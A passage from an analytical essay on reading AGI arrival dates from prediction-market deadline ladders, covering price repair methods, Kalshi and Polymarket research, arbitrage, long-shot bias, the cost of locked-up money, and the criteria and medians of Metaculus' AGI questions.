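One way to repair the prices is isotonic regression, which finds the sequence that never falls and has the smallest squared distance from them. Here it replaces the 2029 contract's price of 34 cents and the 2030 contract's price of 30 cents with their average, 32 cents. Swanson and colleagues weight the average by trading volume. If the 2030 contract had nine times the volume of the 2029 one, both prices would become 30.4 cents.

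Diercks and colleagues repair the prices differently. They start at the most likely outcome (the mode) and build the CDF outwards, so that a bad price in the tails can't affect the centre. In this ladder the most likely outcome is "2030 or later", so we keep the 2030 price, move towards earlier dates, and cut the 2029 price to 30.

| | Market price | Isotonic regression, equal weights | Outward from the mode | Example belief |
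|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Before 2029 | $0.34 | $0.32 | $0.30 | $0.20 |
| Before 2030 | $0.30 | $0.32 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Chance of arrival in 2028 | 24% | 22% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of arrival in 2029 | −4% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Median, constant hazard from 2027 | 2032.8 | 2032.4 | 2032.8 | 2033.0 (true median) |

Both repairs produce a valid CDF, but both still give 2028 at least twice the right probability and 2029 none. They only put the prices in order, so neither would have changed anything if the 2029 contract had stood at 29 cents, which would have been practically as wrong.

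The median is still accurate because it depends on the last rung, which was right. An error in the last rung distorts the median much more. Suppose the contracts trade at 10, 20 and 18 cents because nobody has traded the 2030 contract since an earlier period when traders were more sceptical. Isotonic regression with equal weights sets the last two prices to 19 cents, and the constant hazard then gives a median of 2036.9. Building outward from the mode keeps the stale 18 cents, lowers the 2029 price to match, and gives 2037.5. Leaving out the 2030 contract gives 2033.2, very close to the truth.

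The outward method suits economic statistics because the most likely outcome is usually in the middle of the ladder, among the most heavily traded contracts. On a date ladder, the method can start from the least traded contract, so weighting by volume is safer, and excluding stale contracts is safer still.

### The Federal Reserve paper on Kalshi's economic contracts

The best evidence that ladders can yield good distributions comes from Diercks and colleagues, who studied Kalshi's contracts on consumer price inflation (CPI), core inflation (which leaves out food and energy), unemployment, payrolls, GDP growth, recessions and the Fed's interest rate. They used data on every trade to build a daily distribution for each upcoming release or Fed meeting, applying last trade prices, price differences between thresholds and the outward repair.

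For several of these variables, including GDP growth, core inflation and unemployment, no other market provided a distribution. For the Fed's rate, the main alternative is the federal funds future, a contract that settles on the average rate over a month. Its price gives a mean, so analysts who want probabilities have to assume that only two outcomes are possible. Before the September 2025 meeting, that method gave a 75% chance of a quarter-point cut. Kalshi's prices spread the probability more widely, and for the October meeting they implied some chance of seven outcomes.

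Surveys are the other benchmark. The New York Fed surveys market participants about every six weeks, and the financial data company Bloomberg publishes a consensus shortly before each release. Kalshi's average error 150 days before a Fed meeting was very similar to that of the New York Fed's survey. The table gives average absolute errors, in percentage points, on the day of the release or meeting. The benchmark is the Bloomberg consensus in the first three rows and federal funds futures in the last.

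| | Benchmark | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median | Kalshi mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPI inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Fed's interest rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The gains are modest. For CPI inflation, the median and mode beat the consensus only at the 10% significance level, and for core inflation and unemployment there was no significant difference. The perfect record on the Fed's rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the decision was already clear by the eve of most meetings. The advantage over futures came from one meeting, in September 2024, when a quarter-point and a half-point cut were both possible and Kalshi's traders correctly leaned towards the half point. Swanson and colleagues compared Kalshi's means with two surveys of professional forecasters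 and found that Kalshi's errors were generally similar and in many cases smaller.

An accurate median doesn't guarantee an accurate distribution, so Diercks and colleagues also tested calibration. For each release, they looked up the probability the market had given to values at or below the actual one. If the distributions are right, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many releases, so about a tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast. They ran two tests of evenness on forecasts made on the day of the release and 28 days before it. One test is sensitive to the largest gap from an even spread, and the other to the average squared gap.

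The forecasts for core inflation and the Fed's rate comfortably passed the calibration test, with p-values between 0.20 and 0.62. (A p-value is the chance of a deviation at least as large as the one observed if the forecasts were well calibrated.) Unemployment and CPI inflation had p-values between 0.03 and 0.06, which the paper calls borderline rejections. Both came in low slightly more often than the prices implied, so the prices had overstated the odds of high values. The paper attributes this to risk premia, the extra that traders will pay for a contract that pays out in bad times.

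The tails are the weakest part because, according to the paper, the outermost contracts often trade little and have stale prices. Kalshi's prices also put much more weight than surveys did on severe outcomes in 2025, such as inflation above 4%. The difference could reflect risk premia or a different group of forecasters, and one year of data isn't enough to tell which was better calibrated.

### Why dates are harder

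Economic statistics suit this method unusually well. For the Fed's May 2025 meeting, Kalshi listed 11 contracts, one for every quarter point from 2.75% to 5.25%, when the rate was about 4.3%. The thresholds covered nearly every plausible outcome. Traders knew when the Fed would announce its decision, and because the Fed meets every few weeks, researchers had many outcomes to check.

Date ladders are usually much shorter. Fan and colleagues found 338 ladders on Polymarket with 1,551 contracts, an average of fewer than five each, and 56 of the ladders never had two deadlines with recent prices on the same day. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) also excludes many economic ladders. It requires enough active contracts to identify at least three intervals, and this and its other filters leave only 46 of Kalshi's 100 CPI events and 39 of its 100 core inflation events.

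Trading is also uneven. Swanson and colleagues found that when the time left until a Fed meeting doubled, trading in the nearest contract fell by a factor of about 2.4, and trading in later contracts fell by more. That figure can't be extrapolated to decades. But if date ladders follow the same pattern, the last rung, which matters most for the median, trades least and so has the least reliable price.

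The greatest difficulty is deciding where to place the probability beyond the last rung. Swanson and colleagues assume one more interval of the usual width at each end of a ladder, and they note that the exact choice rarely matters because so little probability lies there. On the three-rung ladder, the same rule would put the remaining 70% in 2030 and give a mean date of 2029.9. That rule is reasonable for inflation but not for this event, because most of the probability lies beyond the last rung.

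More rungs don't guarantee a precise date. Fan and colleagues examined 50 events that had at least two deadlines trading the day before the event, and took the first deadline priced at 50 cents or more as the market's date. For eight events, no deadline was priced that high. For the other 42, the market's date was a median of 18 days after the event, and only 11 were within three days of it.

They also found that only 13% of the information in the prices was about when an event would happen, rather than whether it would. Given the price of the last deadline, the earlier prices lowered the log loss (the penalty under the logarithmic score) for timing by 9% compared with a constant daily hazard, with an uncertainty range of −7% to 26%. So it isn't clear that the earlier prices added anything to the last one for these events. The sample covers 45 conflicts on one exchange. Ladders on technology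 might behave differently, but there is no comparable study of them.

### What keeps a ladder consistent

Traders can profit when prices are out of order, and their trades should push the prices back into order. In the case above, the 2029 contract traded at 34 cents and the 2030 contract at 30. A trader can buy yes on 2030 for $0.30 and no on 2029 for $0.66, a total of $0.96.

| The event happens | Yes on 2030 pays | No on 2029 pays | Total |
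|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| In 2029 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| In 2030 or later, or never | $0 | $1 | $1 |

She can't lose, and gains at least four cents. This is arbitrage, a risk-free profit from inconsistent prices. It seems to keep prices reasonably consistent on Polymarket, where Fan and colleagues checked each ladder once per day and found a later-deadline contract priced more than two cents below an earlier one in only 0.6% of cases.

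Small inconsistencies can survive because trading costs money. If 34 and 30 are midpoints and each contract has a two-cent gap between bid and ask, the sure profit shrinks from four cents to two. With five-cent gaps, the trade would lose one cent unless the event came in 2029. Fees reduce the profit further, and only a few shares may be on offer at the displayed price. From the start of 2027, the trader could also have to wait two years to collect $1 on her $0.96, a return of about 2% a year. If she can earn more elsewhere, the inconsistency may not be worth correcting.

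Exchanges can shorten the wait for settlement. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, studied how Polymarket does this when exactly one of a set of outcomes can win. Suppose the yes prices of four ranges add up to $1.04. Buying no on all four costs $2.96, and three of them will pay a total of $3. Polymarket's converter exchanges such a set for cash immediately. If the yes prices add up to $0.96, a trader can buy yes on all four and be sure of $1, but no converter works in that direction, so she has to hold them until the market settles.

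In sample hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which the yes side was too cheap after fees and 36 in which the no side was. Of 624 episodes they timed, 366 lasted more than 50 minutes. They estimate that traders made about $1.09 million with the converter and $32,000 by holding complete sets to settlement. These results fit the idea that arbitrage works best when traders get their money back quickly, but this wasn't an experiment, and the two kinds of mispricing may differ in other ways.

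*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, 2025) put the total profit on Polymarket at $40 million, of which Gebele and colleagues attribute $29 million to sets of mutually exclusive outcomes. Their stricter method, which counts only trades linked to a conversion or a complete set, gives about $291,000 for the same twelve months. The larger figure includes incomplete sets, whose missing contracts could still have won.

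Deadline ladders can't use Polymarket's converter, because an event in 2028 makes both the 2029 and the 2030 contract pay. Kalshi's method can cover them. It releases collateral when a trader's combined positions, including those on successive thresholds, are certain to pay a minimum amount. The pair in the table always pays at least $1, so if Kalshi applied the rule to it, the trader would get that dollar back at once instead of waiting until 2029. But she may not be able to sell the positions freely afterwards.

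Even free and instant arbitrage would make the ladder's prices consistent but not necessarily correct. For three successively later dates, prices of 10, 20 and 30 cents are consistent, and so are prices of 10, 11 and 12. To move the second set towards the first, a trader has to buy contracts that may expire worthless. If the last contract ends in 2030, she can't correct an extrapolated median of 2032 by trading on the ladder.

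## Why prices of unlikely and far-off contracts mislead

Even a consistent ladder can mislead, because a contract's price isn't always close to the probability that it will pay. The gap tends to be largest for contracts that are very unlikely to pay and for those that settle years from now, and a ladder on the date of AGI has both. The gap arises because exchanges round prices, traders overpay for long shots, and money stays locked up until a contract settles.

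### The smallest price step

An exchange's tick size is the smallest price step it allows. Kalshi sets it market by market, according to its *Fixed-Point Migration*. In April 2026, Kalshi listed three schemes: whole cents throughout, tenths of a cent throughout, and tenths below 10 cents and above 90 with whole cents in between. It has since added steps of a half, a fifth and a hundredth of a cent. Its markets on combinations of events use the finest step below 1 cent and above 99.

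Polymarket's minimum price step shrinks from a cent to a tenth of a cent when the price falls below 4 cents or rises above 96, and goes back to a cent when the price moves back between those thresholds. These figures come from *Get Tick Size*, part of the documentation for PolySimulator, a third-party trading simulator.

Suppose an event has a 0.2% chance of happening and its contract trades in whole cents. The lowest price is 1 cent, five times the fair value, so a buyer at that price loses 80% of her money on average. A trader on the other side pays 99 cents for a no share worth 99.8 cents, a gain of 0.8% before fees. That is too little to attract many traders if the contract takes more than a few months to settle. Even if nobody is buying at 1 cent, an analyst who uses the last trade may record a price of 1 cent. One who uses the midpoint between an empty bid and a 1-cent ask will record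 half a cent.

This error adds up over many small ranges, just as stale prices do in Manifold's yearly buckets. Suppose an exchange lists a separate contract for each year from 2050 to 2099. Each is worth 0.2 cents under the example belief but is priced at the lowest allowed price that covers that value. The contracts for all other dates are fairly priced and total 90 cents. The table shows the median after an analyst rescales the prices to add up to $1.

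| Tick size | Total price of the 50 contracts | Implied median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $0.50 | 2040.0 |
| 0.5 cents | $0.25 | 2035.6 |
| 0.2 cents or 0.1 cents | $0.10 | 2033.0 |

A one-cent minimum price moves the median by seven years. Like Metaculus' minimum density, it adds probability, but far more of it and only to unlikely ranges.

Deadline contracts mostly avoid this problem because their prices are cumulative. The contract for 2050 is worth 80 cents and the one for 2051 is worth 80.2. Rounding to whole cents changes each price by less than half a cent, and the errors don't add up. Contracts with deadlines only days away are the exception. Under the example belief, AGI has about a 0.2% chance of arriving in the first week of 2027. If a contract on that week trades at 1 cent, a reader who assumes the same chance for every week will conclude that AGI has a 41% chance of arriving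 within a year, instead of the 10% in the example belief.

A coarse price step also makes cheap contracts expensive to trade. With whole-cent prices, half the gap between bid and ask is at least half a cent, which is 10% of a 5-cent price. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, found that half the gap was 6.5% to 9%, apparently of the price, on the cheapest tenth of Polymarket's contracts. He attributes this more to a shortage of traders willing to post offers than to any fondness for long shots, but the price step alone could produce a gap of this size.

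### Overpaying for long shots

In many betting markets, longshots are overpriced and favourites underpriced, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, tested for it in Kalshi's prices from 2021 to April 2025. Their data covered 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events. For each contract they recorded the last trade before the market closed, plus earlier prices at 24-hour intervals for up to ten days. They counted the yes and no sides separately, which gave 313,972 prices. They excluded contracts with less than $1,000 in total trading.

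Buyers of contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average. Losses shrank as the price rose, and buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. The percentages differ so much because the same error in cents is a larger share of a low price. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyer loses 40% on average, while the person on the other side pays 95 cents, wins 97% of the time, and gains about 2% on average.

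In probability terms, the bias was small. A straight line fitted to all the yes contracts gives

chance of winning ≈ 1.034 × price − 1.7 percentage points

so a 10-cent contract won about 8.6% of the time and a 90-cent contract about 91.3%. The slope was positive on each of the last ten days before closing and on the closing day itself, with no clear trend. It was also positive at every level of trading volume, and smallest in the 2025 data.

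Every trade on Kalshi has a maker, who posts an offer and waits, and a taker, who accepts it. Over all price levels, makers lost 9.6% on average and takers lost 31.5%, partly because takers paid worse prices and partly because only they paid fees. Kalshi gave its regulator this formula:

fee = 0.07 × number of contracts × price × (1 − price), rounded up to the next cent

Kalshi's fee per contract is highest, at 1.75 cents, when the contract's price is 50 cents. But as a share of the price, the fee is about 6.7% on a 5-cent contract and 0.35% on a 95-cent one, so it adds to the losses on long shots. Kalshi began charging makers too after April 2025.

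Fees and disagreement between traders can't explain the whole pattern, because makers paid no fees and still lost money on cheap contracts. Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders with the strongest opinions become takers and the others post offers. In this model, if beliefs were right on average, makers would earn their highest returns on cheap contracts, which is the opposite of what happened. The model fitted the data only when the average belief was pulled 6% to 12% of the way from the true probability towards 50%. With a pull of 9%, the average trader would think an event with a true chance of 5% had a 9% chance.

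Polymarket provides more evidence, but it is less consistent. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) started from 588 million trades between November 2022 and March 2026. For settled contracts, they calculated what each purchase would have earned before fees if the buyer had held it until settlement. The table shows the average return on contracts bought for less than 10 cents.

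| Category | Every market counts equally | Weighted by money spent |
|---|---|---|
| All | −6.3% | −19.3% |
| Technology | −20.7% | −18.9% |
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% |

Contracts bought at 90 cents or more gained 0.3% on the first measure and 0.8% on the second. Many of the long-shot estimates are uncertain. For the estimates weighted by money spent, the interval runs from −47% to +8% across all categories and from −42% to +4% for technology.

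The long-shot loss across all categories even becomes a 4.1% gain if every event counts equally, however many contracts it has. Events with many contracts had lower long-shot returns, although returns didn't fall steadily as the number of contracts rose. This matters for an AGI ladder, which is one event with many contracts. If AGI doesn't arrive before the last deadline, every cheap yes contract on the ladder loses, but these losses are closer to one observation than to many.

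Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found that buyers of long shots lost money even in markets without fees. Buyers lost money whether they posted offers (−17.6%, weighted by money spent) or accepted them (−22.2%). The largest losses, 28.7%, were in the markets with the most previous trading. The tenth of accounts with the strongest record of buying long shots made 27% of the next month's purchases below 10 cents, but they lost about as much per dollar as everyone else. The bias therefore doesn't seem to come from a small group of unusually bad bettors.

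A separate bias may apply to yes contracts at any price. Bartlett (2026) analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* and found that traders bet too much on yes in markets that mostly settle no. On a date ladder, the two biases would push prices in the same direction on the cheap early rungs and in opposite directions on the expensive late ones.

### Money that stays locked up

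Bürgi and colleagues studied only the last ten days before each market closed, when tying up money costs almost nothing. For contracts that settle years away, this cost can exceed the other two distortions.

Suppose a contract settles in four years and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, which would turn a dollar into 1.04⁴ = $1.17. A trader who buys yes at 50 cents would otherwise have 58.5 cents by then, so she expects to come out ahead only if she puts the probability above 58.5%. A trader who buys no at 50 cents has to put it below 41.5%. At any price, their probabilities must differ by more than 17 percentage points for both to expect to come out ahead, because together they lock up a dollar that would have earned 17 cents.

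Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, give the general version. If p is the price and b is the factor by which money would grow elsewhere, nobody trades whose probability q lies in the band

1 − (1 − p) × b < q < p × b

and the width of this band is always b − 1.

The band extends further below a low price than above it. At 20 cents, a buyer has to think the probability is above 23.4% and a seller has to think it is below 6.4%, because the seller locks up 80 cents and the buyer only 20. If everyone agrees that the true chance is 5%, nobody will pay more than 4.3 cents for yes, but nobody will bet against it unless the price is above 18.8 cents. Prices of unlikely events can therefore stay far too high for years. By the same reasoning, prices of likely events can stay too low.

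Finer ticks don't correct the prices of unlikely, far-off contracts. If an event has a 0.2% chance of happening within four years, nobody has a reason to sell yes below 14.7 cents, whether the exchange allows prices in whole cents or in tenths.

Locking up money also drives traders out of the market. If the holder of a yes share and the holder of a no share disagree by less than 17 points, both would do better to cash in the pair for $1 and invest the money elsewhere. Fees mean that traders must disagree by even more for a trade to be worthwhile. At Kalshi's old rate, a taker who bought at 50 cents needed a probability of about 52% to break even.

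Page and Clemen tested their theory on Intrade, a prediction market of the 2000s, using 512,612 transactions in 1,787 markets. Contracts that traded at 20 cents paid off 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents paid off 87.4%. In political markets, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger in contracts with more than 100 days left, in both political and non-political markets.

Contrary to one part of the theory, people kept buying contracts at prices above 95 cents that had a year or more to run. With interest rates at 5%, no profit-seeking trader should have done so. Page and Clemen suggest that these buyers may have enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the displayed price. The time pattern could also arise because people know less about events that are further away. The longest market in the sample ran for 649 days, so the sample provides no evidence about contracts lasting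 several years.

### How much interest helps

An exchange can narrow the band by paying interest on open positions. According to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Kalshi has done so since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025, at rates close to those of savings accounts and short-term government debt. Both exchanges pay interest on a position's current market value. The yes and no sides together are always worth about $1, so the pair earns the full rate. But a trader whose contracts fall from 50 to 25 cents receives interest on only half of what she paid.

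The table shows how far apart two traders' probabilities have to be before both can gain from a new trade.

| Years to settlement | Could earn 4% elsewhere, exchange pays nothing | Could earn 8% elsewhere, exchange pays nothing | Could earn 8% elsewhere, exchange pays 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| 4 | 17 points | 36 points | 16 points |
| 10 | 48 points | no trade possible | 46 points |

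If traders' best alternative is a savings account paying 4%, earning 4% interest on their positions removes the required gap. If they would otherwise invest in shares and expect 8%, the interest cuts the gap by about half over one year and by more than half over four or ten, but the ten-year gap is still 46 points. "No trade possible" means that the required gap is more than 100 points, so even someone certain of yes and someone certain of no couldn't both gain. If the alternative pays 4% and positions earn no interest, the gap reaches 100 points after about 18 years. Deadline contracts are somewhat better, because yes holders receive their dollar as soon as the event happens.

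There is no good field test yet of paying interest on traders' positions. When the paper discussed here was written, no market lasting much more than a year had opened and settled since the payments began. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* instead describes a simulation with language models as traders. The models received the same information about an event whether it was four days or two years away, and traded with or without interest. Without interest, the longer horizon biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 points in an extension of an earlier theoretical model and 4.7 to 10.9 points in Page and Clemen's data. Interest removed about 83% of the longer horizon's effect on accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders invested at that horizon from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% at the short horizon.

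These results are encouraging, but language models may be more patient and consistent than people. Intrade paid interest at a bank rate on balances above $20,000, but its long-dated prices were still biased. Page and Clemen suggest that its best traders could earn more by reusing their money on a series of short contracts. A trader who gains 2% per bet makes about 10% in five bets. Bank-rate interest wouldn't persuade her to lock up the money for a year, let alone until 2040.

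Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data are also evidence against locked money being the only cause. Polymarket lets traders share collateral across outcomes when only one of them can win, which reduces the cash they need to bet against long shots. If cash were the main obstacle, long shots should have been closer to their fair prices in those events. But long shots lost 25.8% in events with shared collateral and 9.8% in events without it, weighted by money spent. This comparison can't show the effect of sharing collateral, because the two groups contain different events.

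### What happens to an AGI ladder

The next table applies the long-shot bias and the cost of locked money to a ladder with five deadlines, assuming that every trader holds the example belief on 1 January 2027. The second row uses the bias found on Kalshi. The third uses the bias found on Intrade, taken from the S-shaped curve that Page and Clemen fitted to the prices they studied and simplified so that the price equals the true probability at 50%. The last two rows show the highest and lowest prices that could persist if traders could earn 4% elsewhere and the exchange paid no interest. Prices are in cents and follow straight lines between the deadlines.

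| | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 | 2040 | 2050 | Implied median | Implied 75% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair price | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 2033.0 | 2045.0 |
| Long-shot bias as on Kalshi | 11 | 31 | 50 | 69 | 79 | 2033.0 | 2045.8 |
| Long-shot bias as on Intrade | 15 | 34 | 50 | 66 | 75 | 2033.0 | 2049.8 |
| Locked money, highest price | 13 | 38 | 60 | 82 | 92 | 2031.6 | 2037.7 |
| Locked money, lowest price | 10 | 28 | 45 | 59 | 64 | 2035.5 | after 2050 |

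The long-shot bias raises the prices of early contracts and lowers those of late ones. It doesn't move the median, because one of the contracts is priced at 50 cents, but it can move the upper quantile up to five years later. Having money locked up until contracts resolve can shift the median by a year and a half in one direction or two and a half years in the other, even when all the traders agree. This has little effect on the 2028 contract but a very large one on the 2050 contract, which could trade from 64 to 92 cents. Page and Clemen's theory suggests that early contracts will trade towards the top of their price bands and late ones towards the bottom, which would make the distribution look wider than any trader believes it to be.

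The estimated median is less reliable when the ladder ends before the median date. The ladder of three contracts for 2028 to 2030 has no contract near 50 cents, so an analyst has to extrapolate from prices that the bias has pushed up. With Intrade's bias, the 2030 contract trades at 34 cents instead of 30. Extrapolating at a constant hazard rate then gives a median of 2032.1 instead of 2032.8, which makes AGI seem closer than the traders think it is.

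An analyst can try to undo the bias. In the simplified version of Page and Clemen's curve, the correction is

true odds = (price odds)^1.25

where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. A price of 30 cents has odds of 0.43, which become 0.35, a probability of about 26%. If a three-rung ladder really trades at 10, 20 and 30 cents, this correction moves the extrapolated median from 2032.8 to 2034.0. The line fitted to Kalshi's final days moves it only to 2033.0. Both corrections point the same way, but they differ by a year, and neither comes from contracts like these.

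Page and Clemen tested whether the bias was stable enough to exploit. They estimated the bias on markets that opened before mid-January 2005, then simulated trades in later ones. Buying everything above 50 cents and selling everything below earned 9.6% on average. The profit disappears for a trader who discounts future money at 25% a year. The test supports the direction of the correction but is weak evidence of its size on other exchanges. Bürgi and colleagues also think that users could in principle correct Kalshi's prices, and they wonder whether the bias will fade now that traders can read about it.

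The size of the correction should also depend on how long each contract has left, which makes it harder to apply to a ladder. In Page and Clemen's estimates, the exponent that describes the bias, where 1 means no bias, is 0.88 at settlement and falls by about 0.001 for each day remaining. If that formula held for any length of time, the exponent would be 0.52 for a contract with a year left and would reach zero at about two years and five months, when every contract would trade near 50 cents whatever its chances. The formula therefore breaks down before the 2030 rung. For contracts with later deadlines, showing how the median changes under several plausible corrections is safer than publishing one corrected date.

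## What the AGI date questions ask and what they have shown

The most often quoted AGI dates come from two Metaculus questions, one about the first "weakly general" AI system and one about the first "general AI system". In July 2026, their medians were about four years apart. Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket also have AGI markets, but different events settle them.

### The weakly general question

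The older question is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened on 18 January 2020 and closes on 1 January 2200. Its original title was *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* In February 2021, the Astral Codex Ten post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* still described it as a question about the "first AGI". It had its current title by March 2023, so Metaculus probably renamed it between those dates.

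In its 2023 text, Metaculus cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave "high-level machine intelligence" at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while a fifth thought the chance wouldn't reach 50% until 2100 or later. Metaculus asked its users in the hope that they could narrow this range.

A system counts as weakly general if one piece of software can do all of the following:

1. Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges hold a typed conversation and can't tell the program from a person.
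2. Score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program knows what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" is the trophy.
3. Do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam (600 points in 2016). The program has to work from images of the exam pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
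4. Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

None of this requires a robot. The system has to be integrated enough to, for instance, explain its answer to an SAT problem, so four separate programs bundled together don't qualify.

The question can resolve without an independent test, through either a public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people disagree about a system, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The answer is the date on which the system and its abilities were first described in public, which could be long before the vote. Forecasters can therefore reasonably keep some probability on past dates, in case the panel later decides that an older system qualified.

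The range runs from March 2020 to January 2200, with open bounds at both ends. On 31 August 2025, Metaculus showed a 0.1% probability before the range and 2.3% after it.

### Whether present systems already qualify

Current language models solve maths problems much harder than those on the SAT, and many people would struggle to tell them from a human in a short chat. The two conditions on learning are more difficult to judge. A model trained on a large part of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so it fails a strict reading of the third criterion whatever its score. The fourth criterion tests how quickly a system learns a game, and a company has little commercial reason to run that test on its main product.

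Forecasters therefore have to predict both what AI will be able to do and how the author and his two experts would read the rules. A forecaster who expects them to waive the training limit could defend a date in the past, while one who expects them to enforce it might expect to wait years for a research group to train a system specially. Metaculus' list of AGI questions still showed a median for the question on 26 July 2026, so the platform had not yet accepted that a system met all four criteria.

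Other critics doubt that a system that met the criteria would be AGI. In January 2026, the user fergusq commented under the forum post *AI risk timelines* that the forecasts it relied on used poor indicators of AGI instead of a robust definition. They listed the four tests and argued that passing them wouldn't make a system dangerous. The criticism of the tests seems right, since Metaculus chose them in 2020 because they were hard for the software of the time. The objection doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it makes the date less useful to someone planning for AI that can replace most workers.

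### The general AI question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020, seven months after the weak question, and closes on 24 December 2199. Its upper bound is open. A Manifold market that follows the same rules, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, reproduces them. The system again has to be a single piece of software, and at least some humans must be able to complete each task:

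1. Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files. The judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.
2. Control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
3. Answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of a large exam-style benchmark, and 90% on average across subjects.
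4. Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with its first answer to each.

As with the weak question, a credible statement by the developers can be enough, and the author and two experts can decide by majority vote. The biggest difference is the robot requirement, so a system that could do any office job but had never built the model car would not count, although its developer could claim that it was able to build it.

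The general question is easier in two respects, because it doesn't limit SAT exams in the training data and doesn't include a video game. A system could in principle meet its criteria and fail the weak ones. This might explain why, in August 2025, the community gave a 2.3% chance that weakly general AI would arrive after the range or never, but only 1.4% for general AI. Few forecasters may also have paid attention to probabilities this small.

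Some people think even this question is too easy to satisfy. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, the creator worries that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might pass. After Metaculus resolves its question, the market will settle as "no" if the creator feels comfortable using the term AGI for the system that passed. It stood at 76% in a copy from April 2026, but only seven people had traded, and the answer depends on one person's judgement.

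### How the two medians have moved

The table shows the medians on different dates, with the lower and upper quartiles in brackets where known. The March 2026 value comes from Longterm Wiki, a reference site, and the July 2026 values come from Metaculus' list of AGI questions.

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2036 | | Astral Codex Ten |
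| Early 2025 or before | Oct 2027 (Dec 2025 – Mar 2032) | Jul 2032 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 – Apr 2038) | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | | Jul 2032 (Nov 2027 – Dec 2041) | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 – Jun 2030) | | Metaculus |
| About 30 October 2025 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) | Metaculus |
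| 24 December 2025 | | May 2033 | Manifold |
| March 2026 | | Sep 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 July 2026 | Aug 2028 | Oct 2032 | Metaculus |

The second row is hard to date. Its web copy is from February 2025, but its general median is more than two years later than the one in another copy from that month, so it probably shows an older forecast. Another undated median for the general question, from when it had 1,421 forecasters on Metaculus, was 29 November 2031. The February 2025 median of April 2030, with 1,499 forecasters, was therefore unusually early. *Forecasting AGI*, a survey of AGI questions from that month, also put the median in 2030.

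By the end of October 2025, the general median had moved more than three years later, and the gap between the quartiles had grown from 11.5 years to almost 17. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) describes the same swing among people who follow AI. Short timelines spread after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, in late 2024. In the second half of 2025, opinion shifted to later dates than before those models appeared. Metaculus' general median fits that description, but the weak median barely does, because it only returned to October 2027.

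How far the forecasts have moved since 2020 depends on the question. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that the Metaculus community's median was roughly 50 years away in 2020. That may be right for the early months of the general question, whose later median matches the article's 2033. But the weak question stood at 2036 a few months later, in February 2021, so the figure can't describe that one. Comparing the early general median with the latest weak one gives a much larger change than either question has had.

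In the 11 months since August 2025, the weak median has moved 16 months later. A median moves later when time passes without the event, as it did for the example belief, so forecasters may not have become more sceptical.

If probability rises in straight lines between the July 2025 quartiles, about 36% of it was on dates before 26 July 2026. A forecaster who ruled out those dates once they had passed and changed nothing else would have had a new median in mid-2029, almost a year after the published one. The crowd's median therefore moved less than the passage of time alone would justify. We can't tell from the medians whether forecasters became more optimistic about progress, some didn't update, or some think that an existing system will count in the end.

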